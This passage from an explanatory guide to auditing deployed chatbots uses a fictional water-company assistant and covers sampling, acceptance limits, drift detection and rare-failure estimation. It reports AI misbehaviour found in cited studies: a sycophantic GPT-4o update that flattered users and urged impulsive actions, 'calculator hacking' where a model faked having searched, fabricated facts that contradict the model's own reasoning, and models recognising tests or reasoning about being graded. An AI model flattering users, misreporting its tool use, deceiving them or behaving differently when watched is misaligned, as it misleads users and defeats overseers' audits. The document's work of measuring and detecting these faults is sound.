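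There are other reasons for caution. The coefficient fell to 0.13 when Nepal and colleagues left out the planning activity, which had the most demands. In the smaller first study it was 0.10, which could easily be chance, and nothing predicted the outcomes a month later. The researchers also failed to confirm two predictions they had written down in advance: that people who faced more demands would keep more career options open, and that they would have more trouble with conflicting advice.

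The association was with the total number of demands, although Nepal and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from asking again after someone hesitates. The coefficient for repeated demands was only 0.12 and was not significant. Repeats were much rarer, so a real effect would have been harder to detect. For now, the main evidence against repeated asking is that it produced weak commitments.

They also suggest that people feel answerable to a chatbot in a way they don't to a form. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, found some support for this in another randomised trial. Participants set career goals with a coach running on Claude Sonnet or with a written questionnaire on similar topics. Those who talked to the coach felt more accountable for their goals, but two weeks later their progress was not significantly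 different from the questionnaire group's. Across the trial, people who felt more accountable tended to make more progress, so the feeling isn't necessarily harmful, though the trial didn't measure doubt.

### Different participants and newer models

The prompt and the participants both changed between the two studies, so either could explain the falls in praise and advice. The result for challenge is less affected, because the change in participants could have hidden an effect of the new instruction only by cancelling it almost exactly. Randomly assigning people to one prompt or the other during the same weeks would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the participants.

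Both studies used GPT-4o as it was in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT stopped offering it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI also plans to shut down the GPT-4o versions that developers use on 14 January 2027, after which repeating the audit exactly would require special access. Nepal and colleagues call their findings a dated baseline. They expect the gap between countable rules and manner rules to last, because training and benchmarks reward what can be scored, but they have no data from a newer model.

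*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra played the therapist. A model judge sorted their turns into ten kinds of move, including challenge. The models asked questions far more often than human clinicians. Describing the ten moves in the system prompt had little effect, but turning them into tools that the model calls before it replies roughly halved the average difference from the clinicians.

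This suggests that telling newer models about a move may not be enough to make them use it. It doesn't change the 1.2% figure, because a model can differ from a clinician without disobeying its prompt. Five licensed psychologists also agreed poorly on which turns were challenges, with an alpha of 0.335 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance), so the two coders' trouble with this code was probably not due to carelessness.

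### The proposed rewrites

Nepal and colleagues propose replacing the manner rules with ones that an auditor can check in a transcript.

| Rule in the second prompt | What happened | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Do not be overly agreeable or automatically validate | Praise in 51.7% of turns | At most one affirming clause per reply, and no praise in a reply that demands a decision |
| Ask gently challenging follow-up questions | Challenge in 1.2% of turns | A separate step generates one counterpoint per session, and the operator counts and reports those delivered |
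| Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% within the limit | No change |

They would also have the chatbot ask for each decision only once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. Software could check each reply against these rules before sending it.

The auditors caution that the new rules may not work any better, and their data support this. The chatbot broke the rule about asking one question at a time in 39% of turns, even though compliance with that rule can be checked by counting.

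The rule on praise also doesn't limit how often the chatbot praises people. A chatbot that began every reply with "Great" would obey the limit of one affirming clause while praising people even more often than this one did. Limiting frequency would take a rule that covers several turns, such as no praise in two replies in a row. The ban on praising while demanding a decision looks more useful, because 45% of the demands in the second study came with praise.

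That ban is conditional, however, and models may follow conditional rules less reliably. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested different wordings of the standing instructions that developers give to programming assistants. Claude Opus 5 complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time and with conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time, whatever the wording.

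A clearer rule can also change how often a model does something without improving its judgement about when to do it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with vague and explicit versions of safety instructions. The explicit versions made the models more likely to refuse requests, but not reliably better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. An explicit rule about praise might cut deserved and undeserved praise equally. An operator who tries one should calculate the praise rate after each kind of message, as Nepal and colleagues did, because the overall rate could fall even if the agent still gave praise regardless of what the user wrote.

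## Deciding on the result and repeating the audit

The researchers who audited the career-reflection chatbot could only propose changes to its prompt, but the operator of Marlow, the invented assistant, has to decide whether to make changes. Marlow had scope failures in 12 of 400 conversations (3.0%). If nobody set a limit before seeing that figure, the operator can easily persuade itself that it expected about 3.0%.

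### Limits for minor, major and critical faults

Before scoring starts, the operator should sort the possible faults by severity and write down a limit for each class. Marlow's limits might look like this:

| Class | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A fourth sentence, or praise for the customer | Below 10% of conversations for each criterion |
| Major | Work outside the four subjects, or a wrong amount for a bill | Below 2% for each criterion |
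| Critical | Telling a customer that unsafe water is safe to drink | A single case requires action the same day |

At 40,000 conversations a month, a 2% limit allows almost 800 failures. The operator can weigh the harm those failures would do to customers and the company against the drawbacks of delaying an update or using a stricter prompt that refuses more people. Manufacturers set limits in a similar way when they inspect a sample from a shipment. CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling Pareto* (2019), a training text, explains that an inspector can use one limit for a group of faults or a separate limit for each type.

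Critical faults need their own rule because an average can hide them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) graded machine translations of the ancient physician Galen first by overall score alone, then with an added rule that a single critical error meant failure. Six translations scored between 87 and 94, high enough to pass on score alone, but failed under the added rule.

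*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for the same reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. The paper's separate safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one with high-severity violations in 1%. Marlow's operator should look at the count for each class instead.

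If one of 400 conversations contains a critical failure, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 1.4%. A single failure can even be evidence for the lower of two rates. In Kaur's analysis, one failure in 520 trials is about seven times more probable if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five. But a failure that someone can reproduce proves that the system is capable of it, however many other results are clean. The operator should therefore act on a critical failure without waiting to estimate the rate. Finding no critical failures in 400 conversations isn't much reassurance, since by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

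### An acceptance rule

Suppose the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate of major faults is below 2%. The chatbot then fails by default, and passes only if the sample makes a rate of 2% or more implausible.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the chance that a sample of n items contains no more than c failures when the true rate is p:

> chance of passing = Σ [n! ÷ (d!(n − d)!)] × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, added up for d = 0 to c

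With n = 400 and p = 2%, the chance of three or fewer failures is 4.1%, and the chance of four or fewer is 9.7%. The chatbot therefore passes only if the sample contains at most three failures, because allowing a fourth would raise the risk of wrongly passing it above 5%.

Marlow had 12 scope failures, so it doesn't pass. Showing that its failure rate is above 2% would take at least 14 by the same standard. A result between 4 and 13 doesn't show whether the rate is above or below 2%.

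The rule is hard on good chatbots. One with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass only about 43% of the time. A larger sample helps:

| Conversations read | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 1% | At 1.5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 86% | 43% | 15% | 4% |
| 800 | 9 | 99% | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 1,600 | 22 | Over 99% | 94% | 39% | 4% |

The extra reading lowers the chance that the operator spends weeks repairing a good chatbot. The last column hardly changes, so the rule doesn't become stricter towards bad ones. Going from 400 to 1,600 conversations takes 120 more hours, which is worth it only if a needless repair would take longer.

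Another option, which takes less work, is to accept more risk. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a guide to the factory version of these rules, inspectors usually allow a 10% chance of accepting a bad shipment. At that risk, Marlow's operator could allow four failures in 400, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 63% of the time. The number of failures allowed means nothing without the sample size, so an operator shouldn't borrow it from another audit. NIST's example also allows three failures, but in a sample of 52, so a product with a 5% failure rate would pass 74% of the time.

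Reading more conversations after a disappointing result weakens the rule. If the auditor accepts either at most three failures in the first 400 or at most nine in the first 800, a chatbot that fails exactly 2% of the time has two chances to pass, and about 7% of such chatbots will. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks continuously can instead use statistics that remain valid whenever the checking stops, such as those in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026).

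### Comparing two audits

Suppose Marlow's operator switches to a new model and repeats the audit, and this time reviewers find scope failures in 22 of 400 conversations. The rate has risen from 3.0% to 5.5%, or by 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change is

> (p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which runs from about −0.3 to 5.3 points. In monthly terms, the update may have caused anything from about 100 fewer failures to 2,100 more.

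The interval includes zero, but the audit could still have missed a real change. Two samples of 400 had only about a 42% chance of detecting a true rise from 3.0% to 5.5%. An 80% chance requires about 1,000 conversations from each period. Until the operator has audited that many, it has good reason to suspect that the update raised the rate, but not enough evidence to conclude that it did. If the old model is still available, it is better to run both models at the same time on randomly assigned customers.

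Testing more criteria raises the chance of a false alarm. If the codebook has 20 criteria and the auditor tests each for a change at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when nothing has changed, assuming the tests are independent. An operator that does this every month can expect about 12 false alarms a year.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 criteria is tested at 0.25%. That makes real changes harder to detect. With 1,000 conversations in each period, the chance of detecting the rise from 3.0% to 5.5% would fall from 80% to about 40%. It is usually better to name two or three main criteria in advance and treat alarms on the rest as suspicions to check in a fresh sample, where a false alarm is unlikely to recur.

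### Has the chatbot changed, or the traffic?

A real rise in the violation rate could come from the customers. Here are the same two audits, divided into long and short chats:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Long chats | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 17 of 140 (12.1%) |
| Short chats | 7 of 360 (1.9%) | 5 of 260 (1.9%) |
| All chats | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 22 of 400 (5.5%) |
| Weighted to the earlier mix | 3.0% | 2.9% |

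Marlow did no worse in either group. The overall rate increased because long chats rose from 10% to 35% of the sample. To remove the effect of this shift, the auditor applies the earlier mix to the new rates: 10% × 12.1% + 90% × 1.9% = 2.9%. The report should give both 5.5% and 2.9%, since customers did encounter more failures.

This calculation can also hide harm caused by the update. If the new model takes six turns to explain a bill that the old one explained in two, the update made the chats longer, and weighting by length removes part of that harm from the result. It is safer to group chats by what the customer brought to them, such as the subject of the first message, than by length.

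Another way to compare the old and new models is to give both the same past customer messages. One run per message isn't enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 runs for only 92.5% of prompts, and it recommends at least three runs per prompt. Replays work best with the first message of a conversation, because later messages respond to what the old model wrote.

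The reviewers' scoring may also have changed between audits, as a model judge's can. The US school assessment NAEP checks for this by giving its current scorers a pool of answers that earlier scorers marked. Marlow's auditor can do the same with old conversations, but has to weight the results. Suppose the current reviewers rescore all 12 earlier failures and 88 of the 388 earlier passes, and fail 11 of the first group and 2 of the second. Each of the 88 passes stands for about 4.4 conversations, so the current reviewers would have failed about 20 of the original 400, or 5.0% instead of 3.0%. Stricter scoring would then explain most of the apparent rise. This estimate depends heavily on the two old passes that the current reviewers failed, so the auditor should have more old passes rescored before relying on it. Without weighting, the count would be 13 failures instead of the earlier 12,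 which would hide most of the change. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that unweighted agreement figures can mislead in school tests too.

### When to audit again

An operator should repeat the audit after any change to the system prompt, the model, the documents or the kind of customer who uses the chatbot. For Marlow, such changes would include a new tariff file or taking over another water company's customers. A small sample scored on the criteria most likely to change may be enough at first.

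A single line in a prompt can affect the quality of a chatbot's outputs. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests before the change had found no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt.

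Anthropic had introduced the line together with a new model, Opus 4.7. *AI Assurance* (2026) considers changing the model and prompt at the same time the riskiest kind of change, and advises testing each separately first. Two earlier changes, to a default setting and to the software that resumed idle sessions, had also made Claude Code worse. They affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like signs of a general decline. Operators should therefore also repeat the audit after changes to settings and to the software around the model.

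Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve their models. They compared the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its answer. Over more than four months they flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed the details, though one replied that it makes changes regularly.

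This check would cost about 14 cents a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway returned the probabilities it requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require them. Neither method shows whether a change matters to customers, so an alarm should lead to a small audit.

In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) test behaviour more directly. They work for Yellow.ai, which runs chatbots for businesses, and replayed scripted conversations against the prompts of 35 of these chatbots every day for three weeks. When a test fails, a model drafts a repair to the prompt for the operator to review. They report that 99% of the daily runs found no failures. But GPT-4.1 both generated the chatbots' replies and judged them, so a change to that model could have affected both the replies and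 the judgments. They also count random variation as drift, so an operator may rewrite a prompt that has no fault after one unlucky run.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Acceptance rules only catch faults that someone has decided to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its measured results were good, even though some testers were uneasy about it.

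The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for a while.

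OpenAI launched the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI measures such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had added the same kind of rating to the update's training. A model that had learned to please users would do well when users rated it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the launch, OpenAI admits it focused too much on short-term feedback. The testers' doubts were vague, but the testers weren't judging the model by whether it had pleased them.

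OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to let behaviour problems, such as hallucination or personality, block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish the known limitations of each update.

One failure seen in hindsight is too little evidence to judge how much weight such doubts deserve in general. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and if every doubt blocked a launch, few updates would be released. A better policy is to delay the launch until someone has measured the problem. The testers point to the replies that bothered them, the auditor turns the complaint into a criterion, and reviewers score a fresh random sample from both versions without knowing which is which. For Marlow, scoring 400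 conversations from each version would take 80 hours. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a delay of a week or two would have been worthwhile.

The same policy would work for comments from Marlow's reviewers. If several of them write that Marlow sounds pushy and no criterion covers it, the operator should hold the update and investigate, even if every rate is within its limit. But favorable comments, such as a reviewer finding Marlow charming, shouldn't lead the operator to overlook 12 scope failures.

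### What the audit report must contain

A reader who wasn't involved should be able to recalculate every rate and see which choices could have changed it.

| The report gives | So that a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the system prompt, model, settings and documents, with dates | Which chatbot the result describes |
| The period, the exclusions with their counts, the seed and the selection chances | Whether the sample represents the traffic |
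| The codebook, limits and severity classes, with dates and any later rulings | Whether anyone moved the limit after seeing the result |
| Failures, denominator, rate, interval and method for every criterion, including the uneventful ones | Whether the report shows only the alarming or flattering results |
| The number of replies marked "does not apply" or left unscored | Whether missing verdicts could change the rate |
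| The reviewers' training and original scores, and any model judge's version and error rates | How far the labels deserve trust |
| Every critical failure, described individually | Whether an average has hidden one |
| Reviewers' comments that no criterion covers | What the next codebook should measure |
| For a repeat audit, the raw rates, the rates at a fixed mix and the rescored old conversations | Whether the chatbot, the traffic or the scoring changed |

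Customers' conversations are private, so the operator usually can't publish them. It can release a table of scores without the text and let an outside auditor read a random subset of the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

The report should also record what the operator decided and who is responsible for each repair. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) links every repair to the failure that prompted it. It closes a case only when the failure has not recurred in several consecutive rounds of tests and the repair has caused no new failures of the same origin. If Marlow's operator records repairs this way, the next auditor can start by checking whether the previous repairs worked.

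## What the audit misses even when every label is right

Even if Marlow's reviewers labelled all 400 conversations perfectly, their audit of the fictional water company's assistant would miss some kinds of harm. The sample contains only a hundredth of the month's transcripts, and a label covers only what the transcript shows. The reviewers would also see the replies only after customers had acted on them.

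### Faults too rare for the sample

Suppose Marlow tells two customers a month that contaminated water is safe to drink. A random sample of 400 of the month's 40,000 conversations has about a 2% chance of including either case, so monthly audits would take about four years on average to find the first one. Until then, each audit would correctly report no cases in its sample, which by the rule of three is consistent with as many as 300 a month.

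A company can search far more text if people don't have to read most of it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for doing this before a new model reaches any users, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
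2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Freeze a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the cases. The rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

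A study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The data left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the misbehaviour rates don't cover those uses.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

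When the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were about as useful as assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. They beat this assumption on only 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score was no better. They did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but a company doesn't know in advance which ones those will be.

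The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made only partly in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the software after the model's release and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, and report how each change affected the results.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, a fault called "calculator hacking". Nobody was tracking this when the model came out. The automated audit, run later on a simulated deployment, would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but a single case of a fairly common fault is weak evidence of how many other new faults the audit would catch.

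For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better prediction.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This removed any difference in what users were asking, but most of the largest errors remained. They suspect the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

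Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or an account lookup may return something different today. In a separate test on programming agents, another model simulated the tools. A third model then tried to distinguish the real session from the simulated one, and was wrong 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

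### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations also avoid a weakness of ordinary tests, in which a model may detect the test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of traditional tests. The format often made traditional tests recognizable, for example when the questions looked like an exam. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

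They also looked for signs in the model's reasoning, the working text many models write before they answer. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of one group of tests for scheming. An operator that relies on hand-written tests should therefore be cautious about good results, at least for behaviour a model might change when it expects to be graded.

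Marlow's operator could use the method before switching to a new model. Replaying one reply from each of a year's 480,000 conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs in 1 of 160,000 replies. OpenAI doesn't expect its own version to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The operator would have to pay to generate 480,000 replies and have a judge model check each one. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound replies, someone would also have to read about 480 false alarms, which would take 16 hours at two minutes each.

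The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how the customer would have responded. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. But their graders scored one reply at a time, so longer simulations might still catch faults that develop over a whole conversation.

### Estimating still rarer faults

Some newer methods make a rare fault common on purpose, count it, and work back to the original rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with two versions of a model, one from before and one from after some training that made the fault rarer. Each version gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The method reverses the effect of the training by an adjustable amount, α:

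> log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] − constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Values above 0 should give a model that fails more often than either.

In their main example, the model completes a line of code that compares two secret keys, and it fails if the running time of its code could leak information about them. Two thousand attempts by either version typically produce no failures. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The probabilities of those 124 answers also show how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate keeps falling at the same slope, s:

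> rate at α = rate at 4.5 × e^(s × (α − 4.5))

If the slope were 1.5, the trained model's rate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. A slope of 1.3 would triple that rate, so a small error in the slope has a large effect. Still, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts, which can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. One of the other four was about eight times too low.

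*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model. It then uses importance sampling, which weights each harmful reply by how probable that reply would have been from the original. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The estimates can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely fails in the same way as the original. When Reichherzer and colleagues tried importance sampling on their own samples, one estimate was more than 70 times too low.

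*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model, without needing a less safe version. The method uses the model's internal state to identify half-written replies that seem likely to end in a failure, and keeps shifting effort toward them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that a tester can question but not look inside.

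Marlow's operator probably couldn't use the ALE method yet. It requires the full probabilities from two versions of the model, which companies that rent a model don't usually get. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on only one small model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Each estimate needed about 1,000 labelled outputs. A program can label code, but a person labelling 1,000 of Marlow's replies at two minutes each would need about 33 hours.

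The estimate also applies only to a fault and prompts that someone has already chosen. If Marlow gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 times, and 2,000 customers ask that question each month, one of them will get a dangerous answer about once every five months. The operator still needs the log to count how many customers ask the question. Red-teaming is the practical way to find dangerous questions, though it takes skilled testers' time.

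### Harm spread over several conversations

Suppose a customer contacts Marlow six times in three months about a high bill. Each time, Marlow correctly explains the charge and suggests waiting for the next meter reading. Every conversation passes the audit, but the customer has paid for three months of leaking water because nobody suggested an inspection.

A sample of single conversations will almost never reveal a problem that is visible only when two conversations with the same person are compared. If 1 in 100 conversations is selected at random, the chance that both are in the sample is about 1 in 10,000. Even if both were, the reviewers might not know that they came from the same person.

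The stakes are higher for a chatbot that people confide in. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a request can look harmless unless the reader knows that an earlier conversation showed signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of such signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In internal tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so we can't tell how often the model still responds badly.

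The complementary check is to sample customers instead of conversations. Marlow's auditor could draw 50 customers at random from those who contacted it more than once in six months, and read everything each of them wrote. If they averaged six conversations each, the auditor would have 300 to read, which would take 30 hours at six minutes per conversation. Fifty customers are too few to estimate a rate precisely but may be enough to reveal a common pattern.

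The check also reduces customers' privacy. A customer's full history reveals much more than one conversation does, and the operator has to store it for longer and keep it linked to one person. The check won't work if customers can use the chat without logging in, unless the operator has another way to recognise them.

### Groups hidden in the average

Suppose 2% of Marlow's customers write in a dialect that it often misreads, and half of their conversations contain a violation, compared with 2% of everyone else's. The overall violation rate is 3.0%, which may look acceptable. A random sample of 400 conversations would include about eight from these customers, about four of them with violations. Even if every label were right, the auditor might never notice that those four share a dialect, because the log has no field for it.

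*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* found a gap of this kind in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers used software based on linguists' data to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five dialects of English. They also made versions with typing errors. They entered 720 prompts by hand.

When a question about a product included the verb "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus gave a wrong response 6% of the time. When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it was wrong 69% of the time, because it searched for other products instead of answering. Leaving out this verb is common in African American English and Singaporean English. A customer who often leaves it out could reasonably conclude that the assistant was useless, even though the average customer had little trouble.

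The 69% comes from only 36 prompts, and software wrote the dialect versions. The researchers caution that their results show bias against dialect text, and that results from real speakers could differ. They consider prompts from real speakers the best option. Still, the test produced a specific pattern that Amazon could fix, and another operator could search its own log for questions without the verb.

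Marlow's auditor could take 100 real questions and have speakers of five dialects rewrite them. Scoring the replies to the original and rewritten versions would mean reading 600 replies, which would take 20 hours at two minutes each, and the speakers would have to be paid. If the log records a relevant trait, such as the language of the conversation, it is simpler to stratify the sample by that trait. With either method, someone has to suspect a problem with a group before the auditor can check for it.

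### What customers do afterwards

A transcript ends when the customer stops typing, so it doesn't show whether they understood the answer, paid a plumber they didn't need, or phoned the company an hour later. Customers who tried Marlow once in an earlier month and gave up on it don't appear in this month's log.

Some of OpenAI's categories cover only what the model writes, though they sound like measures of such effects. One is "emotional reliance", which means encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot in a harmful way. Graders found it in 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. That rate doesn't measure how many users became dependent, and someone might come to depend on a chatbot even if each of its replies was acceptable.

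The career-reflection trial could detect the extra doubt among chatbot users only because it surveyed people and randomly assigned some of them to a form. Marlow's operator could run a similar trial without a survey by randomly offering each customer either the chatbot or a web form, then counting how many in each group phone within a week. If 10% of one group and 8% of the other phoned, the trial would need about 3,200 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Marlow has enough traffic for that, and the company already records calls. The main drawback is that some customers get the worse service while the trial runs. Phone calls, like complaints, also miss customers who believe a false answer.

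### Reasons that stay out of the reply

Suppose Marlow writes, "Your repair is booked for Tuesday", when there is no booking. A reviewer with the account records can mark the claim as false. Marlow may have misread the record, or its reasoning may have noted there was no booking before it gave a date anyway. The customer receives the same sentence in both cases, but the operator would look for a different fix in each.

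Several of OpenAI's categories depend on this distinction. Williams and colleagues count a "fabricated fact" only when the model presents something as true even though its reasoning indicates that it isn't. Fabricated facts were the most common of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, at 322 in 100,000 replies. Reviewers who see only the replies can count false statements, but they can't reproduce that figure.

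The operator can also store the reasoning with each reply and have a model judge read both. This costs little more than judging the replies alone, but it requires access to the raw reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't make public for its models. Even full access may not be enough in the future. Williams and colleagues warn that models could reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Without the reasoning, an auditor can still change one detail of a conversation and see whether the answer changes, as in the test for sycophancy.

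### Auditing without the logs

A journalist or regulator usually has access to neither the chatbot's reasoning nor its conversations. One substitute for the conversations is WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations volunteered by users. Sheahan and Carroll tested it by replaying about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and comparing the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in private traffic.

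They report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). For categories such as lying about tools, the average error was 3.6-fold when the judge could see the model's reasoning and 4.0-fold when it couldn't. The difference was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error about tripled without the reasoning. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to distinguish a fault that occurs in 1% of replies from one that occurs in 0.01%, but probably not from one that occurs in 3%.

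Sheahan and Carroll found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents, systems that carry out longer tasks with tools, as for the others. That figure must come from a different calculation than the 3.6-fold average, because six of the eight categories in that average are the agent-related ones. The errors are probably larger because WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of its conversations have no more than two user messages.

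In this study, an OpenAI model also graded the replies of OpenAI's own models, both on WildChat and in the private traffic. If it consistently overlooked some fault, both rates would be too low and the prediction would still look accurate. When Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies, they acknowledged that their judge might be "marking its own homework". They repeated the comparison with another judge and got almost the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Outsiders can rerun the WildChat half of the study with a different judge, but only OpenAI can rerun the half that uses private conversations.

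WildChat contains no conversations with a water company's assistant, so an outside auditor of Marlow might try to build a copy. The dialect framework advises this only if the auditor knows the system prompt and the underlying model, and has access to that model. The auditor should also ignore faults that the real chatbot has extra software to prevent. For example, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot uses a calculator, so arithmetic errors by a copy without one would be no evidence about the original. The auditor should also ask both chatbots some of the same questions and compare the replies.

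The researchers tried this with Rufus, although they knew it was a poor candidate. To make the copy, they gave GPT-4o mini a system prompt from the internet that was supposedly Rufus's. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express doubt or ask for clarification. The researchers couldn't compare accuracy, because the copy had no access to Amazon's products. A copy of Marlow would have no bills or repair notices, so it couldn't reproduce many of the mistakes that matter most to customers.

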